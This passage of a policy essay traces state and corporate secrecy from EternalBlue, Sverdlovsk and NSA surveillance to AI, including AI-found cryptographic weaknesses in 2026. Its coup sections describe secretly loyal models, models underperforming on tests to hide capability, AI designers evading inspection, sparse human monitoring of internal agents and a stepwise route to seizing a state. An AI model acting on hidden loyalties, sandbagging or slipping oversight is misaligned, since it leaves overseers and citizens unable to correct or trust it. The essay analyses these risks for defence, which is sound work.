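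WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, and Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, estimated that hospitals and clinics cancelled over 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June 2017 Russian military hackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and caused damage the White House estimated at $10 billion.

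The hospitals share some of the blame, since Microsoft had already released a fix for most of their computers. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, many hospitals would still have been slow to install the fix. But they would have had about five years to do it instead of two months, and attackers would have had to write their own exploit instead of downloading one made by the NSA.

### How often others find the same flaw

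EternalBlue was stolen, but someone else could have found the flaw independently. Two studies from 2017 give very different estimates of how often this happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, examined about 200 exploits for zero-days (unknown flaws). It estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,000 flaws in browsers and other software. It estimated that someone independently rediscovers 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

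The studies measured different things. RAND's exploits came from a private group that had chosen flaws it could use, and such flaws may be harder to find than average. Herr and colleagues mostly counted duplicate reports to software developers, so their sample favoured flaws that many people were hunting. RAND could also miss rediscoveries that spy agencies kept secret, which makes its figure too low for judging the danger.

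Small yearly rates add up over time. If the chance of rediscovery is *r* each year, the chance that someone finds the flaw within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ

Over five years, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is about 25% at RAND's rate of about 6% a year, 56% at 15% a year and 67% at 20%. An agency that keeps 100 flaws secret should expect others to find about six of them within a year at the lowest rate and 20 at the highest.

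Both studies predate AI models that can search for flaws. If several companies and governments run similar models on the same software, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and a flaw will not stay secret nearly as long. But AI also makes a stockpile more valuable while it lasts, because one model can find thousands of flaws where a human team might find dozens.

### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

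On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use today. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, an academic cryptographer called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

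Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). It did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and it kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for protecting the most important systems.

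The companies identified themselves on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The companies have not explained how much of the work the models did. The statement credits the researchers, but ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models. The companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret.

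These weaknesses are separate from the papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November, which concern the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards and which outside cryptographers have been able to check. In July the company also published attacks on a new method for digitally signing messages and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher, described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic has therefore published its theoretical results but withheld the one that affects systems people rely on today.

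Nobody in the government or at the two companies has said publicly which methods are weak, or by how much. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's technical guidance that the problem is probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web traffic. The guidance tells operators to look for these curves but still accepts larger curves and RSA as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's guidance already specified the larger versions in 2025. According to Soghoian, Schneier later heard from a source he considers reliable that one of the 256-bit curves, P-256, was "broken".

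Even if that is true, "broken" can mean different things. A 256-bit curve is supposed to take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, and cryptographers may call it broken once someone finds a much faster attack, even an impractical one. On a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second, an attack of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take 40,000 years, and one of 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks. Citizens don't know which is closer to the truth.

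There is a good case for withholding the method. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and a foreign intelligence service that had the method could start using it long before the work was finished. Officials can also tell people to switch without explaining the attack, because replacement standards already exist. Hurst points out that people can upgrade without first settling which curves are weak.

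The case for hiding even the names of the affected methods is weaker. If the names were public, a hospital or bank could replace its most exposed systems first. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that knock important systems offline. He also says that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Rivals could learn from the names where to look, but they can already learn some of that from Valsorda's guess.

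Delaying a fix does more harm with encryption than with most software flaws. A later fix protects a computer against future attacks, but it can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded. Each month of delay therefore adds to the messages the agency may eventually read. In a press release quoted by Schneier (2026) in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read once they can.

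Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, and kept them secret for its own use, the country missed a chance to start a calmer migration years ago. There is no public evidence that the NSA knew, but it hid its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis for at least 16 years, so its silence doesn't show that it didn't.

### Attempts to control the research

Soon after the announcement, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering new restrictions. Researchers doing sensitive work on cryptography with AI might need security clearances, and the agency might see their findings first (Constantin 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). Another proposal would make it harder for customers to use commercial AI to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters' sources also said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused such work at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and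 Google in November (Faisal 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). The NSA disputes this account and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

Compulsory review before publication would go further than the voluntary review of the 1980s. It would give an agency that breaks foreign codes early knowledge of weaknesses in everyone's codes, and perhaps a say in when the public learns of them. Requiring clearances would also again limit who could work on new ideas. GCHQ took almost four years to turn Ellis's idea into a working method because few people could think about it.

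*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the companies oppose limits on their research, arguing that laboratories outside the United States could also make such discoveries. The argument serves their commercial interests, but their experience supports it, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

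### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, and people began dying. Officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, so admitting the truth would have exposed an illegal programme.

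The American government suspected an accident and asked Moscow about it in 1980. Soviet doctors were still presenting the meat explanation to American scientists in 1988, and the biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who found it plausible. The KGB had taken hospital records, but two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed the spores in.

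In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said that the military had caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk when it happened. Meselson and a team of American and Russian scientists then worked out what had happened. They interviewed survivors and victims' relatives to find out where each patient had been during the day in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, running south from the military compound. Farm animals had died in villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

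Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published the results in 1994 as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They compared the strip with old weather records and found that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought and ate it, rather than along the path of the wind. The team counted at least 66 deaths and estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores.

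The lie hid guilt, and it may also have caused deaths. Antibiotics can prevent anthrax in people who have inhaled spores but are not yet ill, and some victims fell ill weeks after the release. Doctors treated and vaccinated many residents once they recognised the disease, but with a prompt warning they would have known whom to treat first. It is unclear how soon the laboratory noticed the accident, so nobody can say how many people a warning would have saved.

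### Comparing the cases with AI

| Secret | Who held it | How long it lasted | Who was harmed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ and the NSA | About 3 to 7 years for the ideas, 28 for GCHQ's role | People who could have used it sooner, and its uncredited inventors | Academics rediscovered it, and GCHQ later told its story |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | About 16 years | Users of weaker ciphers | Academics rediscovered it |
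| Nicolai's voice scrambler | Its inventors, under a government order | About 6 months | The inventors | Publicity |
| EternalBlue | The NSA | More than 5 years | Hospitals, companies and others worldwide | Thieves published it |
| The December 2026 weaknesses | Anthropic, OpenAI, and the US and British governments | Months so far | Nobody, as far as the public knows | The details are still secret |
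| The cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak | The Soviet military and government | 13 years | At least 66 people died in the release, and the lie misled survivors and families | Yeltsin admitted it, and scientists confirmed it |

A model's weights are most like EternalBlue, because a thief can use either without understanding how it works. Microsoft could fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but a developer can't switch off a stolen copy of its model.

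Training methods are more like public-key cryptography, because competitors working on the same problems can rediscover them, and in AI this may take months instead of years. A dangerous ability that outsiders have not thought of is closer to differential cryptanalysis, because they cannot defend against an attack they do not know is possible. Secret review rules are most like the order on Nicolai, because the companies that must follow them can at least complain.

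Secret uses of AI, and accidents with it, most resemble the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. A competitor can rediscover a training method, but people can't learn through research that their government used a model to select them for surveillance, or that a company's system caused a failure at their hospital. They have to rely on surviving records and an insider willing to talk. In Sverdlovsk, two pathologists preserved evidence by hiding it from the KGB for more than a decade.

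## How exclusive access could let a few people seize power

Soviet officials needed many people's cooperation to lie about Sverdlovsk, and two pathologists withheld theirs. Anyone who rules unlawfully depends on cooperation in the same way. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can ignore orders, workers can strike, and any of them can tell the public. If AI could do their jobs, whoever controlled it would need far fewer people to cooperate. If the AI were also secret, the people who might resist would not know about the threat.

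### How refusal has stopped coups

In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers across the country went on strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank would not give him money. He fled within a week. In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, legislators voted it down within hours. The constitutional court later said the legislators had time to vote because people protested and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

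Refusal often fails to stop coups, and more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions can be enough if the rest of the army stays out, so plotters try to look as if they have already won. Established democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect others to be loyal too.

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes state power by using AI in place of the human supporters it would once have needed. The most detailed study of this danger, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. If such AI needed no more computation than a human brain, a company could perhaps run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each could work five times as many hours a year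 as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

Forethought names three things that would make a coup easier: AI workers that obey one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to AI capabilities useful for seizing power.

### AI staff loyal to one leader

An AI's open loyalty to a leader matters only if the AI is good enough to replace people in an army, a ministry or an AI company, the institution lets it replace them, and it puts the leader's orders above the law. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict.

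It is hard even for honest developers to build military AI that refuses illegal orders. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each accuse the other of breaking the law, and a robot may lack the facts to judge who is right. Commanders may also dislike a weapon that judges whether their orders are legal, but one that obeys regardless removes the check that worked in Moscow in 1991, when armed men refused an order.

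If an army builds robots that obey the president even when his orders break the law, secrecy makes that mistake harder to correct. Legislators can object before the robots are deployed, but only if they know the rules that tell the robots whom to obey. When those rules are classified, outsiders may first learn about them when the robots are used against them.

AI models may refuse to help with a power grab. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave, which instructs them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. A model that reliably followed such a rule would in one way be a better check than a soldier, who could be coerced through threats to their family.

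A company that trains its model to refuse harmful requests can also train it to comply. Some employees already use versions with few safeguards, which they need for research. Someone plotting to seize power could also divide the work into tasks that look innocent on their own, such as drafting a legal opinion or planning a lobbying campaign. Refusals therefore protect the public less against the people who run the company than against outsiders and junior staff.

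### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty, roughly as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it, if someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person or group (the "principal") and hidden this from its operators, auditors and users. An organization that buys such a model to do the work of staff can't find out whose side it is on. Copies of the model could fill a whole department, rather than the single post a human spy would fill.

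In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about their own makers in particular. Both cases show that a model on public sale can favour its owner without anyone announcing it, though such a bias need not be deliberate and neither case amounts to a plan to take power.

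According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained freely available models to secretly favour a principal in certain situations. Auditors who could only question the models could not tell them from normal ones. Asking a model directly about its loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. These loyalties were narrow, and nobody has publicly shown a model that pursues its principal's interests across many situations and chooses for itself when and how to act.

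*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out three conditions for a secretly loyal model to cause a catastrophe. The model must learn the intended loyalty without becoming strange in other ways, hide it, and be capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. The writer thinks models already meet the first condition or soon will. The writer is least sure about the second, because developers can read much of a model's reasoning and stop it from communicating privately. Models would meet the third once they could do AI research by themselves. A secretly loyal model could then behave well for years while passing the loyalty on to its successors.

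The risk of hidden loyalties in AI makes safeguards inside an AI company more important than the army's checks when it buys a product. A chief executive whose researchers are mostly AI systems that follow orders could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. By the time the army tested a product, the systems that designed it might already be trying to get it through the test. Foreign spies could try to plant such loyalties too. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes states as attackers with almost unlimited budgets, but insiders start with direct access to the training data and machines.

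Defenders have some advantages. According to the same essay on secretly loyal AIs, a human still has to tell the AI researchers what to do, so investigators can read what the humans typed instead of trying to understand everything the AI did. The list of likely principals is also short, by the writer's count about 25 people of most concern, mainly leaders of powerful states and AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 people if it includes every employee with the necessary access. Testers can check whether a model treats any of them unusually well.

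Companies can also check each other's models, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. This works only while the companies' models are about equally capable. If one company pulls far ahead, its rivals' models may be too weak to detect hidden corruption in its own. The writer thinks one company is more likely than not to pull ahead.

### Exclusive access

A person or small group has exclusive access when nobody else can use the same AI capability. This access can help in a coup only if the capability is useful for taking power and the lead lasts long enough to use it. Exclusive access removes the check that rival groups exert on each other. An excellent AI strategist gives a government little advantage if its opposition has one too, but a government that has the only one may win every contest for years.

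Forethought expects access to the best models to narrow, both across companies and within them. Fewer companies may be able to pay for the largest training runs, and the first to automate its research may get far ahead of the others. Within a company, managers may restrict dangerous abilities to a few employees, and AI may replace many of the researchers who now need the best models for their work. Chief executives could exempt themselves from the restrictions by saying that full access makes them more productive, and presidents could do so by citing national security.

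Secrecy also lets a group surprise its opponents, who can't prepare for a capability, copy it or demand a share of it if they don't know it exists. The leaders of a company could instruct a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it. When Forethought wrote in 2025, American law did not require companies to disclose what their internal models could do. California now requires risk summaries, but companies don't have to mention a chief executive's private use of a model in them.

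Competition is currently a strong protection, because several companies are close together and exclusive access to any one ability lasts weeks or months. OpenAI had its own model for vetted defenders within about two months of Mythos Preview, and both companies found the recent weaknesses in cryptography. The protection weakens when AI is accelerating research, because a six-month lead is then a much bigger advantage. Competition between companies also doesn't limit what a chief executive can do within one of them.

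Another objection is that insiders would expose the plot. Suppose it needs 100 people who understand what they are doing, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI reduces the number to ten, the chance rises to 82%. These figures are invented, and real plotters would choose people they trusted, but the example shows why replacing staff with AI helps a conspirator even if the remaining staff are as honest as before. Whistleblower laws can raise the chance that each person speaks, but they can't help if only the conspirator knows.

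A government can keep a dangerous AI capability from the public without giving one person sole access. Forethought proposes that developers share AI capabilities in political strategy as widely as possible and give hacking tools first to those who defend critical systems. Several government bodies would oversee military research, and many employees and outside auditors would have access to the models that do AI research. Terrorists would still be shut out, but no official or executive would have exclusive access. Withholding a capability from everyone is safe only if no insider can bypass the restriction.

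### From a hidden lead to control of the state

Forethought describes several routes to a coup. The one below starts in a company and combines all three dangers.

1. AI takes over most of a company's research, and the company tells nobody how far ahead it is. If the government or a competitor found out now, they could demand access, send in auditors or hurry to catch up. The lead would then be much less useful for a coup.
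2. The chief executive starts using the strongest model without any record of the requests, saying that records create legal risk, and replaces more researchers with AI. A security engineer or board member who noticed the missing records could still insist on restoring them.
3. The chief executive has the AI researchers make the next models secretly loyal. Auditors with the training code and data might find the change, and the company could go back to an earlier, clean model.
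4. The army buys robots and planning software that these models designed, because nobody else's are as good. Discovery would still prevent the coup, but the army would have to give up equipment it had come to rely on.
5. The chief executive gives the order. Some machines seize the capital while others disable the forces that might intervene. Everyone now knows, and only units that don't depend on the company's AI, or off-switches that its software can't override, could stop the coup.
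6. The new ruler uses AI to replace officials and workers who refuse to cooperate. The strikes and disobedience that defeated Kapp would no longer have the same effect.

Discovery is easiest in the first three steps, when the only evidence is inside one company. Once the army is involved, many more people could notice something wrong, but they would be inspecting a product whose designers had planned for the inspection.

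The fourth and fifth steps are the weakest part of the story. Force still depends on machines and on people to mine the metal, make the ammunition, refuel the vehicles and guard the prisoners, and no country has publicly replaced a large part of its army with robots that fight on their own. Forethought replies that an army need not automate everything, because a few battalions have been enough in the past. It also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But the low price only matters if the robots can do the work, and Forethought concedes that they would need significant technical progress to match people at all physical tasks.

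A company could also build a private army of drones in its own automated factories. This would be even harder to hide, because factories need land, power and suppliers, and satellites can photograph them. It is plausible only if the company already has a huge, legitimate robot business that it can quickly convert.

### Company leaders, heads of state and officers

The possible plotters start with different advantages, so each would need AI for something different.

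| Possible plotter | Already has | Would need AI to supply | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | The strongest models and wide power over staff | Armed force | Employees, the board, auditors and competitors |
| Head of state | Legal authority over the army and the civil service | Soldiers and officials who don't refuse | Civil servants, courts, legislators and AI suppliers |
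| Senior military officers | Troops, weapons and perhaps secret hacking tools | The obedience or inaction of the other forces | Other officers, civilian ministers and AI suppliers |

A head of state would find it easiest to start, because he already has the authority to demand obedience from the army's machines. Tanks may never appear in the streets. Forethought describes a hypothetical president who puts all advanced AI under one agency, keeps the best AI political strategist for himself and wins landslide elections with it. He prosecutes opponents selectively, then secretly stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and uses it to claim emergency powers. Many of the early steps could be legal, so a court or newspaper would have trouble saying when the coup began.

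Officers planning a coup already have soldiers, and their main worry is what the rest of the army will do. In another of the study's scenarios, most of the army takes advice from the same AI system, and a few officers with access to the best hacking tools break into it. They then use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Plotters used to seize radio stations for the same purpose. An army that took advice from several unrelated systems would be harder to fool.

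The head of a company would find it hardest to seize power, because he has no police, troops or legal claim to govern, and the state can arrest him. But he is the best placed to keep the early steps secret, because he can decide what the company records and who sees it.

### Power without a coup

Stix and colleagues describe a related danger that does not require anyone to plan a coup. A company could use AI to speed up its own research in secret and gain growing economic and political power without the government noticing. Democratic institutions may then break down suddenly or slowly lose their influence.

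Rules against helping with a coup and searches for hidden loyalties would not stop a company from gaining power legally with models that were openly loyal to it. If such a company became the only supplier of services essential to the state, ministers might hesitate to regulate it even if nobody had threatened them. The government would need early information about how capable the company's internal models are. Stix and colleagues therefore want companies to share that information with selected officials, and to set rules for which employees may use the strongest systems and for what.

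This scenario is harder to test than one involving a coup because no single event would confirm it. Large companies have long had political influence, and a successful product is not in itself an attack on democracy. The scenario also assumes that the company can turn research into power while selling little to the public, since sales would reveal what its models could do.

### What 2026 has changed

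When Forethought published its study in April 2025, all three dangers depended on AI far more capable than any that existed. Some of that AI now exists. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports how much work AI has taken over inside the companies. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. AI did most of the task from a general request in 26% of the company's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

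Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues infer that there are 50 to 100 million records a week in total, so people read about one in every one to two million. They worry mainly about AI that disobeys the company. But the lack of human review would also help a chief executive who used obedient AI to seize power, and monitors built to catch disobedience might not flag that activity at all. Reading what people type to the AI can catch plotters only if someone outside their control does the reading.

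People still choose the direction of AI research and approve large training runs and releases, so a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model today would have to get it past many engineers. This protection may not last. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI will develop its own successors without people.

Mythos Preview makes it more believable that a few people could weaken a government's defences by hacking, but adds little to the case that they could govern afterwards. With such a model, a small group could more easily disrupt a country's communications or banks at a critical moment, such as the night of a disputed election. Switching off an army's radios would confuse its soldiers, but it wouldn't make them obey the hackers. There was also no robot army for the model to take over, and it struggled against well-defended networks.

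Project Glasswing made such an attack harder, but it also let a private company decide who could prepare for one. Outsiders can't tell whether the project's unnamed members include any parliament or election authority.

Armies have also moved closer to the conditions the study assumes. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that frontier models now serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and help choose targets. The models advise and assist people, who can still refuse an order.

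The American government has weakened one of the checks that Forethought favoured. In its study, Forethought recommended contracts that let AI companies limit what governments do with their models, because a president can't change a contract alone. The June memorandum bars companies from switching off military systems without permission. That rule would hinder a company's chief executive who wanted to seize power, but it also removes one way to stop a president who misuses those systems.

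### One central project or several

Some people want to combine the leading American AI companies into a single project. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Intelligence agencies could help a central project guard a single set of model weights, and the project would have no domestic competitor to race against. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, fewer competitors also meant fewer accidents.

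In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a single project would improve security or safety. One project has fewer places to attack, but it is a more valuable target, so China would try harder to break in. The government could also require or provide strict security at several companies. Pooling the country's chips might widen the American lead over China enough to allow a pause for safety work, but China might respond by pooling its own, and pausing a project founded to beat China would be politically hard. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because rivals examine each other's products and want to look responsible.

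Davidson and Hadshar are more confident about how a single central project would affect power. No other American developer would have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct, and nobody else would have comparable models to check its systems for secret loyalties. The project would have little reason to sell its best systems, since customers could not go elsewhere. It would also work closely with the president, so AI developers and the presidency, which can now resist each other, would become more like one institution. Davidson and Hadshar conclude, with much hesitation, that a central project would probably do more harm than good.

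Whether to centralize advanced AI development in a single project depends largely on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Suppose such a project would halve that risk but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by eight percentage points, and suppose both outcomes are equally bad. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10%, so by their estimate the project would reduce that risk by less than five points and add more risk than it removed. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should favor the project, because it would reduce the risk by 25 points.

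Public ownership is a separate question, because a state could own several competing laboratories. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution leads to calls for political control. Nationalisation would transfer power from the head of a company to a head of state, who already commands an army. It would make citizens safer only if courts and legislators could see what the laboratories were doing.

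If a government built a single project, it could divide control over it. Forethought suggests oversight by legislators, courts and allied countries, and letting several companies sell access to the project's models. The United States and Britain set a precedent for shared control in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, when they promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone without each other's consent. But these arrangements would last only as long as the project's leaders kept to them. Davidson and Hadshar say they have not seen a convincing answer to what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became powerful enough.

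## Surveillance, policing and courts when the technology is secret

Secrecy can weaken resistance long before anyone attempts a coup. In a country with working courts, people who object to how officials use a technology can protest only if they know about the practice, sue only if they can prove it harmed them, and dispute its results at trial only if they can see how it produced them. American cases from before the current AI models show how secrecy can prevent all three.

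### A secret reading of a public law

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI ask a court for records "relevant to" a terrorism investigation. The law was public, but the court that handled these requests, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. In May 2006 it accepted that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant, because some of them might lead to a terrorist. Phone companies then sent the NSA daily lists of who had called whom, when and for how long, though not what they said.

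Citizens could not object to this interpretation because officials had classified it. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about it as a member of the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out, but he could not legally say why. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then added "not wittingly".

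Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order addressed to the phone company Verizon. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection programme, and Congress voted to end it within a month.

The government pointed out in its defence that more than a dozen judges had approved the programme and that analysts needed grounds for suspicion before they looked up a number. But an independent government privacy board reported in 2014 that it knew of no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The board also found that the secret court had written no opinion explaining the legal basis until 2013, seven years after first approving the programme. Officials feared that disclosure would lead terrorists to change how they communicated, but they could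 have published their interpretation of the law without naming anyone they were watching.

### Proving harm from secret surveillance

A person who sues over suspected secret surveillance has to show the court that it affects them. A 2008 law lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans, without a warrant for each target. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued because they often talked to foreigners who were likely targets. Some had started flying abroad to speak to these contacts in person.

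In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, the Supreme Court voted five to four in February 2013 to dismiss a challenge to NSA surveillance. To sue in federal court, plaintiffs must show an injury that has happened or is "certainly impending", a requirement called standing. The majority held that these plaintiffs could only speculate that the NSA would intercept their calls, and that they had chosen to pay for flights to avoid that risk. Only the government could reveal whom it was targeting, and it refused to do so.

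The majority reasoned that if anyone could make the government confirm or deny surveillance by suing, a foreign agent could use the courts to find out whether the NSA was listening. It also relied on the government's assurance that prosecutors would notify defendants when they used evidence from the programme, so that defendants could challenge it. But the Justice Department was not notifying defendants when the evidence came from the programme indirectly. It began to do so in October 2013, after the Snowden leaks.

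The leaks also gave some people standing to sue. Because the American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, the leaked order showed that the NSA had its records. The ACLU sued and won the 2015 ruling. Prosecutors had charged Snowden under the Espionage Act for the disclosure that gave the ACLU standing.

Even a lawsuit backed by evidence of surveillance can be dismissed. In 2021 another appeals court found that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had enough evidence of NSA interception to pursue the question of whether it had standing to sue. The court dismissed the case anyway, because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

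### Evidence with a hidden source

Criminal defendants don't have to prove standing, but they can't challenge a search they know nothing about. A cell-site simulator, often called a StingRay after a common brand, imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity and location. The FBI made local police sign a confidentiality agreement before they could get one. The agreement that the sheriff of Erie County, New York, signed in 2012 forbade him to disclose the device in court without the FBI's written approval. It also let the FBI ask him to have a case dropped to keep the device secret.

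The FBI argued that even small details about cell-site simulators, which police use to track phones, could help criminals avoid them, and it was prepared to lose convictions to keep those details secret. In Tallahassee, Florida, Tadrae McKenzie faced at least four years in prison for robbing a marijuana dealer with a BB gun. After a judge ordered the police to show the device to McKenzie's lawyers, prosecutors offered him six months' probation. The secrecy helped McKenzie, but defendants whose lawyers didn't think to ask about the device got no such offer.

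Secrecy also delayed any ruling on whether the police were breaking the law. A Baltimore detective testified in 2015 that his department had used cell-site simulators about 4,300 times since 2007. In 2016, a Maryland appeals court ruled that police need a warrant to use one. It criticised the department's confidentiality agreement for keeping judges from learning what they were asked to approve.

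### Trade secrets in criminal trials

A defendant may know which technology the state used and still be unable to examine it. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge considered scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from a person's record and answers to a questionnaire. It rated Loomis a high risk. Northpointe, the program's developer, treated the weight given to each answer as a trade secret.

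Loomis argued that he could not tell whether the score was accurate without knowing the formula. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers entered into the program and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court did require future reports to include a warning to judges that the formula is secret and that the scores describe groups of offenders. The warning gives judges reason to be cautious, but they cannot tell from it whether a particular score is too high or by how much.

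In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that companies should have no special right to withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants. Trade secrets are protected to stop competitors from copying a product, and criminal defendants are generally not competitors. When companies sue each other, judges routinely let the other side's experts examine secret code on condition that they keep it confidential, and Wexler sees no reason to give less access to defendants who may go to prison.

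Companies answer that every disclosure risks a leak, and that experts can judge a program by testing it on known samples. But such tests can miss flaws. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City to show a defence expert the code of a program its laboratory used to interpret mixed DNA samples. The expert found that the program sometimes discarded data without alerting the user.

The code would help the defence less with a modern AI model, because nobody can read its weights the way they read a formula. Defence experts would have to run the model and see how its answer changes when they alter the evidence. Courts have begun to order some disclosure. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that prosecutors had to give Francisco Arteaga, a robbery suspect, details of the facial recognition system that had picked him out, including its error rates.

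### What it costs to read everyone's records

Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2012 case about GPS tracking that "in the pre-computer age" the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Following someone for weeks took so many officers that police reserved it for important cases. Computers allowed far fewer people to collect the same information, but people still had to read it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and a large network of informers in 1989, for a population of about 16 million.

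AI models can now do much of the reading that surveillance requires, which lowers its cost. They can link a person's messages, payments and movements, summarise them and answer questions about them. If an agency already holds records of 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) per person per day and wants a 200-token daily summary, a model would need to read 3.65 million tokens and write 73,000 per person each year.

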